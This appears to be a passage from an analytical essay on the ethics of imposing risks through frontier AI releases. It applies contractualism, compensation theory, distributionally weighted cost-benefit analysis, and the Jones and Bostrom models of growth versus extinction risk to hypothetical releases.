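*A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis* (Hermansson and Hansson, 2007) sets out seven questions about the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit and those who decide. Hansson later used the same three roles in the method of ethical risk analysis. The table gives rough answers for the general release of a frontier model.

| Question | Answer for a general release |
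|---|---|
| Do the people exposed benefit from the risk? | Users do. People who never use AI benefit indirectly, if at all. |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | It is doubtful, since some people gain a great deal and others only face the risk. |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it fairer? | Partly. A developer could fund defenses for exposed groups, but nobody can compensate the dead. |
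| Do the people exposed decide? | Very few do. |
| Do they have the relevant information? | They have some, but company reports rarely describe who is exposed or how likely the harm is. |
| Are there people who can't be informed or take part? | Yes, including young children and people not yet born. |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes, through revenue, investment and influence. |

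Companies decide how much risk is acceptable partly because governments left the decision to them. Koessler and colleagues recount that companies agreed in the Seoul commitments to set the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". Ziosi and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem how to design acceptance criteria that relate to actual harms, and think affected members of the public should work on it along with companies, researchers and standards bodies.

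A developer has good reason to withhold a detailed account of its weakest safeguard or a list of vulnerable water plants, since either would help attackers. But a general description of the kinds of towns at risk would reveal much less, and it would let residents ask whether they live in one.

The answers can also change with how a developer releases a model. If water companies get the model a few months before everyone else and use it to find and repair flaws, the exposed towns benefit. One bad answer does not by itself make a release wrong. Parents decide on risks for small children who can't take part in the decision, and surgeons earn money from operations that endanger their patients. Several bad answers together are more worrying, and the people exposed to a frontier model may get no benefit, have no say and lack the information they would need to object.

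### Contractualism before and after the event

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a more exact test, called contractualism. It holds that an action is wrong if it breaks principles for general behavior that nobody could reasonably reject. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) explains two rules for deciding which objections are reasonable. People can object only for reasons of their own, so they can't add their complaints together. They also can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

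Suppose killing Bob would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Bob's complaint is that he would die. The strongest complaint on the other side is one person's slight discomfort, so killing Bob is wrong however many people would feel better.

Bob's fate is certain in this example, but in most accidents nobody knows in advance who will die. Ex ante contractualists assess each person's complaint before the outcome is known and discount the harm by how unlikely it is. Ex post contractualists consider the position of whoever will be harmed, provided we can foresee that someone will be.

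Endörfer illustrates the difference with an Amish farmer called Jeb, who gets no benefit from air travel but lives under a flight path. Jeb and ten million people like him each have a one in a million chance over their lifetimes of being hit by debris from a plane. On the ex ante view, airlines may fly, because Jeb's complaint is tiny and passengers would lose a lot if flying stopped. On the ex post view, flying without compensation is wrong, because about ten people will suffer terrible injuries, and each will have a stronger complaint than a passenger who has to stay at home.

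Many people find that conclusion absurd, and Johann Frick's argument for the ex ante version makes the opposite conclusion attractive. Rüger (2018) describes the argument in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralyzed leg. Another gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If a healthy life is worth 10 and a life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8, the riskier vaccine is worth 9.99 on average to each child, so every guardian who cared only about their own child would choose it.

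About 1,000 children would die from the vaccine, but whoever chose it could truthfully tell each family that it had been the best bet for their child. An ex post contractualist would choose the paralyzing vaccine, because death is a worse burden than a paralyzed leg. Rüger notes that Scanlon, who originally reasoned ex post, has since changed his position and credited Frick's work.

Frick's argument works best when everyone exposed to the risk also expects to benefit. The children all need a vaccine, but Jeb does not need a plane, and the farmer with no internet connection may not need a frontier model.

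### Does it matter whether anyone knows who is exposed?

Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it because of cases like this one. A villain puts 26 hostages in separate boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of much thicker glass. A bystander must choose between a shot at the ordinary box, which will kill the person inside, and shots at the other 25, which will leave the people inside with permanent but fairly minor disfigurements. The bystander can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the ordinary box. Any contractualist would protect Zeta, since death is a far greater burden than disfigurement and the other hostages can't add their complaints together.

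Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so each hostage seems to have a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary one. If a disfigured life is worth 9.5 out of 10, a shot at the ordinary box gives each hostage an average of 9.62, compared with 9.52 for shots at the other boxes. Frick's version of contractualism now favors killing the person in the ordinary box, although only the visibility of the hostages has changed.

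A similar problem could arise with release B. A developer that had never looked into the state of water plants would estimate everyone's risk at 1 in 10 million. If it investigated, it would find that a million people face a risk of 1 in 100,000. By choosing not to investigate, it could make the strongest complaint against the release look 100 times weaker. Frick's partial answer is that ignorance is an excuse only when finding out would take more resources than anyone could fairly expect. A leading AI company could probably afford to survey water plants.

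*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) offers a more complete answer with a version of ex ante contractualism in which a person can complain about the risk they objectively face, even if nobody knows who they are. One example involves a dust cloud that will kill exactly one Californian, who has a particular genetic predisposition. If the government releases the dust, that person is certain to die, so their complaint is against certain death, not against a 1 in 40 million risk. The residents of the exposed towns are also definite people, so each can object to a 1 in 100,000 risk whether or not the developer has worked out which towns those are.

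### The three releases

Contractualists who reason ex ante would compare the highest risk that each release imposes on any one person. Those who reason ex post could follow Steuwer's suggestion and rank people in each possible outcome from worst off to best off, then ask how likely the person in a given position is to die. The table applies both methods to a single year.

| | Release A | Release B | Release C |
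|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk to any one person beforehand | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that whoever turns out worst off dies | 99.995% | 99.995% | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that the tenth worst off dies | 54% | 54% | 1 in 10 million |
| Chance that the thousandth worst off dies | practically zero | practically zero | 1 in 10 million |

Ex ante, each person has the same complaint against A as against C, and it is very small. A 1 in 10 million risk of death shortens the life expectancy of someone with 30 years left by about a minute and a half. A user who would lose a useful medical assistant if the developer withheld the model could easily have a stronger complaint, so A and C would probably be permissible.

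In release B, each exposed person with 30 years left loses an average of about two and a half hours of life every year. That might still be less than a typical user gains. But Endörfer cites Yunmeng Cai's point that people can reject a principle if it allows more risk than a similar benefit requires. If new control software for the water plants cost $100 million, the 99 million people who benefit from the release could pay for it at about $1 each. A principle that let the developer skip this step would be hard to justify to the exposed million.

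Ex post contractualists would treat releases A and C differently, because A will almost certainly kill somebody, whose complaint is about dying, while C will almost certainly kill nobody. They could therefore forbid A, which kills about ten people a year, and allow C, which could kill 100 million, even if the benefits were the same.

Steuwer uses similar examples to criticize the ex post view. In one, each of 40 million Californians faces an independent 1 in 40 million risk of death from a malfunctioning weapon, so there is a 63% chance that at least one of them dies. In another, a gas has a 1 in 40 million chance of killing them all. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but the strongest discounted complaint is much weaker for the gas. Steuwer concludes that an ex post contractualist would have to allow the government to use the gas if the alternative was one man in Florida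 losing a leg.

Adding the Californians' complaints together would avoid this result, but contractualists have a reason to refuse. In an example of Scanlon's, Jones, a worker in a television transmitter room, is getting painful electric shocks, and the only way to help him is to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Contractualists want to help Jones however many fans are watching. Steuwer asks why, if millions of tiny complaints about risk can add up to one death, millions of tiny complaints about football can't add up to more than Jones's pain.

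The ex post verdict also depends on how much activity one considers at once. In a city of 100,000 people, release A has about a 1% chance of killing anyone in a year. A developer that assessed one city at a time would never foresee a death, even though about ten people would die across the whole population. Scanlon's test applies to general principles, which is a reason to consider everything a principle would permit.

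Häggström gives a similar warning about extinction. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept up to a 2% chance of human extinction from continued AI development. If companies treated 2% as acceptable for each new model, and the risks were independent, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Release C carries a much smaller risk. The chance of a disaster would take almost seven million years to reach one half, so even a principle that allowed many such releases might give nobody a strong complaint. Release C is alarming because the possible loss is so large, but contractualists exclude the size of the loss when they refuse to add up complaints.

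### What counts as a benefit to the people exposed

Developers can reply that the people at risk will also benefit. This is a good defense when the risks are very small. A farmer who never uses AI might gain far more than a minute and a half of life if researchers used a model to develop a cheaper malaria drug.

But the benefit has to reach the person exposed. An average across the population can hide people who get no benefit or face high risk. The benefit also has to depend on taking the risk. If a clinic could have the same diagnostic assistant with stronger safeguards against misuse, its patients' gains would not justify releasing the assistant with weaker ones. A developer should count only the benefit its release adds. If a similar model is already available in the village, the new one may bring the farmer little benefit, even if AI in general has helped the farmer a great deal.

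The risk from a release may begin at once, while a new drug takes years to test and perhaps longer to reach a poor country. An older farmer could bear the risk and die before the drug arrived. A promise of future benefits would be more convincing if the developer had committed money to providing them, or had a record of doing so.

### Paying for the risk or for the harm

Jeb could receive compensation in two ways. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the injury. The airlines could pay that amount to each person who is hit, or they could pay 50 cents to each of the ten million people at risk and nothing more to anyone. The expected cost is $5 million either way.

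Suppose Jeb has a 1 in a million chance of losing an arm in an accident, and the airlines can either pay him $500,000 if it happens or pay everyone 50 cents in advance. Before the accident, the two offers are worth the same to Jeb on average, so he has no reason to prefer the $500,000. If the airlines offered everyone a dollar instead, he would have a reason to choose the dollar. But most people would think it outrageous to tell Jeb, after he had lost an arm, that he had already had his 50 cents. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists can't explain why, and calls this the callousness objection.

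One reply is that people dislike risk and would rather have insurance. Endörfer answers that the airlines could raise the unconditional payment until people accepted it, for example to $10,000. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, or $1,000 for each of 100 million passengers, whereas compensating only the people who were hit would cost each passenger 5 cents. Passengers could reasonably object to paying $1,000. But most people would probably accept much less than $10,000 to give up insurance against such a remote loss, so the callousness objection still holds in many cases.

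Another reply is that people have a duty to help an injured man whether or not they caused his injury. Endörfer thinks this leads to a dilemma. If the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it covers the full $500,000, ex post contractualists can rely on it too and no longer have to forbid flying, so the ex ante version loses one of its main advantages.

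Ex post contractualists can therefore permit many risky activities as long as victims receive enough compensation. Compensation would suit some harms that AI might cause, such as stolen savings or damaged equipment. But a developer could not use it to excuse recklessness. Endörfer gives the example of someone who loads five bullets into a six-chambered gun, aims at a stranger's legs and pulls the trigger. This is wrong even if the shooter pays for all the damage.

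Deaths are harder to compensate. In release A, a developer could spend $100 million a year on payments of $1 to each person in the population or $10 million to each of about ten bereaved families. The larger payments would help far more, but they would compensate the families, not the people who died. In release C, compensation would be impossible because nobody would survive to receive it.

Madeleine Hayenhjelm proposes a stricter limit in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*. She argues that some harms can be repaired even though money can't fully make up for them, and that it is wrong to impose a risk of more such harm than people could realistically repair. This would count against a developer with $20 billion in assets whose model could cause a $100 billion disaster, unless insurers, other companies or a government were ready to repair the rest.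 The limit doesn't depend on a precise probability, which AI developers rarely have. But it could forbid imposing a very small risk of disaster even when the people exposed would gladly accept it in return for the benefits.

### Developers who share the danger

The people who build frontier AI would die in release C along with everyone else. This gives them a reason to be careful and makes it less likely that they are knowingly sacrificing others for their own benefit. Neither reassurance applies to release B, because the developers probably don't live in the exposed towns.

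Even in release C, sharing a danger does not give someone permission to impose it on others. People may take risks with their own lives that they may not take with other people's. Häggström's taxi driver is in the car too, but he still needs to ask his passengers.

Developers may also accept a risk for reasons that other people don't share. Häggström points out that the leaders of these companies know about the danger. In 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the risk of a very bad outcome from AI at 10% to 25%. Häggström suggests that such leaders may carry on because they believe someone else would build the technology anyway, because they think their own company should get there first, or because of overconfidence or commercial incentives. Häggström admits that these are guesses about their motives. Some of the reasons could be good, but someone who doesn't own shares in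 the company or trust its judgment has less reason to be persuaded by them.

They may also differ in their moral views. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that many people in AI development lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. It warns that some of them might risk human extinction for the chance of a universe full of happy AI systems. The commentary is a polemic, and many utilitarians are very worried about extinction. But someone who believes success would be worth trillions of happy lives might accept a much higher risk than someone who mainly wants their children to grow up.

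### Is an equal risk a fair one?

Everyone in release C has the same chance of dying, so nobody can complain that they bear more risk than others. People could still complain about who benefits from the release and who makes the decision.

Imagine that release C makes an investor rich, saves an office worker 100 hours a year and does nothing for a farmer. Under Hansson's theory, the release is unfair to the farmer because the exchange does not work to the farmer's advantage. The unfairness is slight because a minute and a half of life is a small loss, and a small payment or a share in some later benefit might remove it. If everyone instead faced a 2% risk, a person with 30 years left would lose about seven months of life on average, and few people would consider a small payment a fair exchange for that.

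The same risk of death also takes more expected life from some people than from others. At a 2% risk, a child with 70 years left would lose about 17 months on average, while a patient with one year left would lose about a week. The patient might sensibly accept the risk for a chance that AI would help find a cure, and the child's parents could just as sensibly refuse it. Since one release would expose both the child and the patient, following either choice would impose it on the other.

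Control is unequal too. If a lottery chose one citizen at random to decide on the release, everyone would have the same chance to decide, and that citizen would have no special reason to favor the company. A company may decide just as wisely, but the farmer never had a chance to influence its choice and cannot reverse it.

An equal risk is easier to defend if the people who bear it have authorized someone to decide on their behalf. They don't have to agree unanimously, and who should take part is a separate question. A defender of the company could reply that people accept many decisions they have no part in, such as how a pilot lands their plane. But passengers chose to board the plane, and a public authority licensed the pilot. Equal exposure alone can't establish that anyone has authorized the developer to decide for them.

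### When concern for each person costs more lives

People who prefer to add up harms have a powerful reply. If a release had a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, the expected number of deaths would be 8,000, as Häggström calculates. Yet each person could complain only of a one in a million risk, which an ex ante contractualist could treat much like Jeb's. Häggström gives the figure serious weight but does not consider it decisive, because experts still disagree about how to multiply very small probabilities by enormous losses.

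Concern for individuals can also lead a government to choose the measure that saves fewer lives. Suppose it can afford only one of two measures. New control software would remove the risk to the million people in release B and save 10 lives a year. A system for detecting new viruses would reduce the risk to each of the 100 million people from 3 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million and save 20 lives a year. The software would reduce each exposed person's risk by 1 in 100,000, which is 50 times the reduction anyone would get from the detection system. An ex ante contractualist would therefore choose the software, and about ten more people would die each year than with the detection system.

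*Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) discusses this conflict between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John thinks ex ante contractualism explains many people's reactions to such cases but may not fit all of them, so it might be only part of an ethics of risk.

Frick faces the same difficulty in the case of Jones, a trapped miner. The mine's owners can either rescue him or spend the money on safety measures that would reduce 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones because none of the other miners has nearly as strong a claim. With 1,000 other miners, however, the safety measures would save 20 lives on average, and Frick concedes that his theory goes too far in still favoring the rescue.

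Ex post contractualists have less trouble here. They can compare Jones's death with the deaths of the miners who will later have accidents, and many accept that the number of people harmed can break a tie between equally serious harms. Endörfer uses this to explain why ambulances may ignore ordinary traffic rules if they save more people than they run over. By the same reasoning, ex post contractualists could choose the virus detection system. But the number of people matters only when the harms are comparable. If a release would kill ten people and its benefits were convenience and entertainment, ex post contractualists would still have to forbid it, and Endörfer accepts that the theory is demanding in such cases.

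Frick's solution is to let other moral principles take over when too many lives are at stake. Rüger objects that a theory with this exception can't be tested, because its defenders can use the exception whenever they dislike the result. An AI developer could exploit it in the same way, pointing to the small risk to each individual when a release had a high expected death toll, and to the low expected death toll when a release put a few people in serious danger. To prevent this, someone would have to decide, before assessing a model, how many extra expected deaths would justify overriding the strongest individual complaint.

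## Does adding up costs and benefits hide who loses?

Contractualists refuse to add different people's gains and losses together, but governments routinely do. Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on everything a decision would change, then subtracts the losses from the gains. Anthropic's risk-benefit determination and the July version of the FRONTIER Act use looser versions of this test. A decision can pass the standard version even if it makes millions of poor people worse off, and correcting for this can reverse the result.

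### Winners who could compensate losers

Almost every large decision makes somebody worse off. To get around this problem, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change counts as an improvement if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still come out ahead. The test doesn't require the winners to actually pay.

Suppose a model's release would give one million people who earn $50,000 a year a saving of $100 each. It would also expose ten million people who earn $5,000 a year to a small risk of fraud and power cuts, at an average cost of $5 each. The gains total $100 million and the losses $50 million, so the release passes a cost-benefit test with a net gain of $50 million. Each winner could give ten losers $5 each and still be $50 better off.

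The sum of costs and benefits is the same whether or not the winners compensate the losers. If they don't, ten million people lose 0.1% of their yearly income on average so that one million richer people can gain 0.2% of theirs.

Defenders of the test reply that people who lose from one decision will gain from the next, so everyone should benefit if governments apply it consistently. That is plausible for decisions about roads in different parts of a country, but less so when the same towns, with the same outdated water plants, bear the extra risk from every new model.

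### The value of a statistical life

Analysts also need a money value for changes in the risk of death. They usually infer it from what people pay for safety or are paid to take risks. Suppose 10,000 workers each take an extra $1,000 a year to do a job with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death. Each year they receive $10 million in total and one of them dies on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This is a price for many small risks, and hardly anyone would accept $10 million for certain death.

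People with more money can pay more for safety. If willingness to pay rises in proportion to income, and the value of a statistical life is $10 million for a person with an income of $50,000, then it is $1 million for a person with an income of $5,000. Economists disagree about how closely the value follows income, but few doubt that it rises with income.

Release B exposes one million people to a 1 in 100,000 risk of death each year, so 10 are expected to die each year. The analysis records this as an annual loss of $100 million if these people earn $50,000 a year, but only $10 million if they earn $5,000. New control software that removes the risk for $100 million would pay for itself in one year in the first case and in ten years in the second. In the 1990s, economists working on a report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in rich countries at least ten times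 as highly as deaths in the poorest, and several governments objected.

American agencies avoid this within the United States by using the same value for everyone, whatever their income. But a uniform value can work against poor people if they have to pay for their own protection. Suppose the software costs each exposed person $80 a year in higher water bills. At $10 million per life, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk is worth $100, so the software passes the cost-benefit test. Someone with an income of $5,000 might value the same protection at $10 and would rather keep the $80 for food. This objection doesn't apply if the developer pays.

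A uniform value also counts a death at 85 the same as a death at 5. An alternative is to value years of life. If a typical 40-year-old has 40 years left, $10 million is $250,000 a year. The death of a child with 70 years left would then count as $17.5 million, and that of an 85-year-old with six years left as $1.5 million. This would make COVID-19, which mainly killed older people, look less costly than a disease that killed the same number of young adults. In the early 2000s, the US Environmental Protection Agency tried valuing the lives of people over 70 at 37% less in some of its analyses. It stopped in 2003 after protests against the "senior death discount".

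### Weighting a dollar by income

An extra $100 can pay for a month's food in one household and go unnoticed in another. As the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) explains, analysts who know how much more a dollar is worth to a poorer person can adjust for the difference, so that each weighted dollar stands for the same amount of welfare. They multiply each person's gain or loss by a distributional weight:

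w = (reference income / person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. If η is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone, as in the standard test. If η is 1, a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, and if η is 1.4, about 2.6 times as much.

With a reference income of $50,000, the richer group in the example has a weight of 1 and the poorer group a weight of 10^η. The table shows how these weights change the net gain of $50 million.

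| η | Weight on the poorer group | Weighted loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $50 million | Gain of $50 million |
| 0.30 | 2 | $100 million | About zero |
| 1.0 | 10 | $500 million | Loss of $400 million |
| 1.4 | 25 | $1.26 billion | Loss of $1.16 billion |
| 1.5 | 32 | $1.58 billion | Loss of $1.48 billion |

The result changes sign at an η of about 0.30, because the gains are twice the losses and 10^0.30 is about 2. The reference income affects the size of the result but not its sign. With a reference income of $5,000, an η of 1.4 gives a loss of $46 million, which is the same loss measured in dollars that are worth more.

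Estimates of η are well above 0.30. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites one of 1.3 from surveys of people's happiness and a later one of 1.5 that combined several methods. These estimates describe how much people care about money, but they can't show whether one person's welfare should count the same as another's, which is a moral assumption the weights depend on.

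The formula is also designed for small changes. The average loss of $5 might be a 1 in 500 chance of losing $2,500, which is half a year's income for the poorer group. As a person's losses grow, each further dollar lost means giving up something more important. With an η of 1.4, the $2,500 loss would hurt about 1.6 times as much as the formula implies, so the correct weight would be about 40 instead of 25.

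Even a high weight doesn't guarantee that the losers get anything. If each of the million richer people gained $1,300 instead of $100, the release would pass at an η of 1.4, and the ten million poorer people would still be worse off.

### Guidance in Washington and London

Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on analyzing new regulations. In November 2023, OMB replaced the 2003 version with one that let agencies weight costs and benefits by income, using an η of 1.4 and the US median income as the reference. If the median household earns $75,000, a dollar counts as $4.70 for a household earning $25,000, 25 cents for one earning $200,000 and less than 3 cents for one earning $1 million. The abstract of *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes the weights as one of several new options.

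OMB told agencies not to apply the weights to deaths if they already used a uniform value of a statistical life. In the earlier example, willingness to pay values a poorer person's life at $1 million and a richer person's at $10 million. An η of 1 gives the poorer person a weight of 10, which brings the value of both lives to $10 million. A uniform value therefore already includes a weight. If an agency weighted it again at an η of 1.4, it would value the poorer person's life at about $250 million.

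Many specialists objected, including all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, who signed a letter against the proposed weights. OMB kept the weights in the final version anyway (Xie, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). A little over a year later, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, an executive order of January 31, 2025, told OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the one from 2003, and OMB did so in February. The 2003 version asks agencies to describe separately how costs and benefits fall on different groups, but it has no formula for weighting them.

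Britain still includes distributional analysis in its guidance. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) tells officials to show which groups end up better or worse off, including through taxes and benefits. The housing ministry, MHCLG, says in its appraisal guide that distributional weights are most relevant to policies that help people on low incomes relatively more. It also says analysts should present weighted results beside unweighted ones, which lets readers see how far the conclusion depends on the weights. London Datastore's *The Green Book 2026 updates following the 2025 review* notes that the new edition restates the importance of distributional analysis but adds no major guidance on it.

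Under either country's guidance, the main total would usually leave out the losses of a farmer abroad. The Green Book normally counts only residents of the United Kingdom, apart from special cases such as foreign aid. Under the reinstated American circular, analysts focus on US citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023). If the ten million poorer people in the example lived in another country, the main total would exclude their losses and show a gain of $100 million. Weights can't correct this because they apply only to losses that are counted.

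### Would taxes and transfers do it better?

Many economists think a government should choose whatever policy produces the largest total net benefit and then help poor people through taxes and benefits. If it gave a poorer person's benefits 25 times the weight of a richer person's, it could spend almost $25 of richer people's money to deliver $1 of protection to a poorer person. Giving the poorer person $10 in cash instead would leave both groups better off. Weighting also ties help to whichever project is under review, so a poor family near a water plant might benefit while an equally poor family elsewhere gets nothing.

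In the example, a government could allow the release, collect $75 million from the million winners and pay $50 million to the ten million losers. Even if administration and the side effects of taxation used up the other $25 million, the winners would still be $25 million ahead. Blocking the release would also protect the poorer group, but it would forgo all the gains.

This argument is convincing only if the winners actually compensate the losers. An agency that approves a release usually has no power to tax the winners, and a legislature that has the power may never use it. Compensation is harder when the losers live abroad, because no government can tax the winners in one country and automatically pay the losers in another. A developer could set up a compensation fund itself as part of the release.

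A tax credit also won't help the ten people who die each year in release B. A government could pay everyone at risk in advance, but the money would protect them only if they could spend it on reducing the risk, and one household can't replace the control software at a water plant. In cases like this, it makes more sense to pay for the safeguard than to hand out cash.

### Jones on growth and extinction

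The same questions arise when the possible gain is enormous growth and the possible loss is human extinction. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), built a model of this choice. It measures how well off a person is with a utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is a person's yearly consumption, and γ (gamma), like η in the distributional weights, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The constant ū makes being alive better than being dead, which has zero utility in the model. When γ is 1, the second term becomes the logarithm of c. When γ is above 1, utility can never exceed ū, so even infinite wealth would have a limited value.

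Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. He stresses that he made up the risk figures. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. A 1% risk of losing a year of life is therefore as bad as losing about 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so on this calculation society should use the AI.

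But life becomes more valuable as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption adds less. Society should stop once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, since the expected loss from the 1% risk then equals the benefit of the growth.

| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
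| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the risk is 2% a year, the cost starts at 12% of consumption and society should never use the AI. With a γ of 1, doubling the yearly risk from 1% to 2% thus reduces the time society should use the AI from 40 years to zero. Companies can't estimate the risk nearly that precisely. Anthropic's range for a new biological weapon spanned a factor of 400.

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble in which humanity either dies out at once or gets the benefits of AI. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

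| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and a doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a γ of 2 or 3, unlimited wealth justifies only slightly more risk than rapid growth does. Longer lives make far more difference. The last column assumes that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. People get tired of extra consumption more quickly than of extra life, and Jones points out that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends mostly on whether AI leads to medical advances that lengthen lives.

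The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of people, so releases A and C would be equivalent under it. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that this view would lower the acceptable risk.

### Who gets the growth?

Jones notes that people on low incomes should be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption is worth more to them. The table uses his formula to show how large the difference can be, assuming a γ of 2, a 1% yearly risk and 10% growth for everyone.

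| Yearly consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Years of AI use the person would choose | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 11% |
| $40,000 | 6 | 4.5 | 4% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0 | 0% |

A policy based on the average person would be too cautious for the first of these people and too risky for the third. The first person's life matters no less than the others'. They accept more risk because they need the money more, which is also why willingness to pay gives a poorer person's life a lower value.

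The result depends on how much growth reaches the person on $20,000. If average consumption grew by 10% a year but theirs grew by only 2%, a 1% risk would be as bad for them as losing 2.5% of their consumption. That is more than they would gain, so they should refuse. The model gives everyone the same growth rate, so it can't show this kind of conflict.

It also breaks down for very poor people. At $5,000 a year, the formula with a γ of 2 gives life a negative value, which would mean the farmer is better off dead. Jones fitted the formula to average American consumption, and he warns that it may be unreliable where a year of life seems worth less than a year's consumption. With a γ of 2, that happens below about $11,000. The model is therefore of little use for assessing the people whom a global average is most likely to hide.

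Jones also leaves out the possibility that waiting would make AI safer. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) added this possibility to the model. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause was the best choice under some assumptions.

### Bostrom on people now alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom focuses on whether to wait before building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He considers only the interests of people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares humanity to a heart patient who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation now, wait for a better surgeon or go without.

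The simplest version of the argument assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then raise average life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%, because (1 − risk) × 1,400 would be more than 40. If it added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

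Age and illness change these limits. For the same gain of 20 years, someone with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25%, and a patient with one year left up to 95%.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting makes a launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which the risk is falling. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The formula then gives different launch dates for people of different ages.

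| Expected years left without superintelligence | Best wait | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 12.7 years | 13% |
| 40 | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 10 | 4 months | 48% |

If everyone waited for the launch date that suits the youngest group, about 72% of the oldest group would die before the launch. If the launch came after a four-month wait, the youngest group would face almost four times the risk they would have chosen. A heart patient decides only about their own operation, but any single launch date imposes one group's choice on the others.

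Bostrom's figure for the average person probably overstates the harm of waiting. The model turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a steady death rate of 2.5% a year, but most people alive now will die decades from now. The current rate is only about 0.76% a year, based on 170,000 deaths a day in a world of 8.2 billion people. With that rate, the formula gives a best wait of about 20 years, when the risk would have fallen to 6%. The best wait would be somewhat shorter in practice, because the death rate would rise as these people aged.

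Caring less about the distant future generally favors a later launch, unless life afterwards would be much better than life today. Valuing the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth also favors waiting. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of the more detailed versions of his analysis, the best course is to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years. He adds that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving the work to less careful developers, and that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

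In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he is older than most people now alive and so, by Bostrom's reckoning, would lose more from a delay. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that counting life-years leaves out ordinary people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. The reply was that people do have such wishes, but that concern for children favors a later launch while concern for aging parents favors an earlier one.

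### Priority for the worse off

Bostrom also considers giving extra weight to people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. He argues that this favors an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain. He finds that, on average, people in poor countries have fewer years left to live than people in rich countries, even though they are younger.

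In the example with incomes of $50,000 and $5,000, giving extra weight to the poor turned a gain into a loss. In Bostrom's analysis, it strengthens the case for taking a risk, because the poor and sick receive the treatments, whereas the poorer group in the example only bore a cost. His analysis leaves aside which countries would benefit most.

If the farmer has 40 years left and only a 10% chance of getting treatments that would add 20 years, the highest risk worth accepting is just under 5%, down from 33% with guaranteed access. If the treatments would extend life to 1,400 years, even a 10% chance of getting them would justify a risk of 77%. Access in poor countries therefore matters a great deal if AI brings ordinary medical progress, and less if it nearly ends aging. COVID-19 vaccines were slow to reach low-income countries, which is a discouraging precedent.

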